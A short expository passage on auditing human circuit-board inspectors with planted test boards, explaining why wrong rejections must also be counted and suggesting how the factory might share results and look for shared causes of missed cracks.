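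An inspector who loses money or standing for each missed fault can easily protect themselves by confirming every flag. They would catch all the test boards and score 100%, but would also remove 200 sound boards from the batch each shift. If each board cost $20 to retest or replace, that would come to $4,000 a shift. The factory therefore needs to count wrong rejections too. It can get this count from the 20 confirmed boards that go to the second inspector each shift, using an electrical test to settle any disagreement.

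The factory should probably tell inspectors about the test boards before introducing them, show each person their own results first and keep the results out of pay decisions. These suggestions are a judgement, because the feedback experiments did not compare different ways of using the results. The factory should also compare inspectors before trying to correct one of them. If they all miss the same kind of crack, the cause is more likely to be poor lighting, too little time or a misleading fault score, which the process engineer can do more about than the inspectors can.
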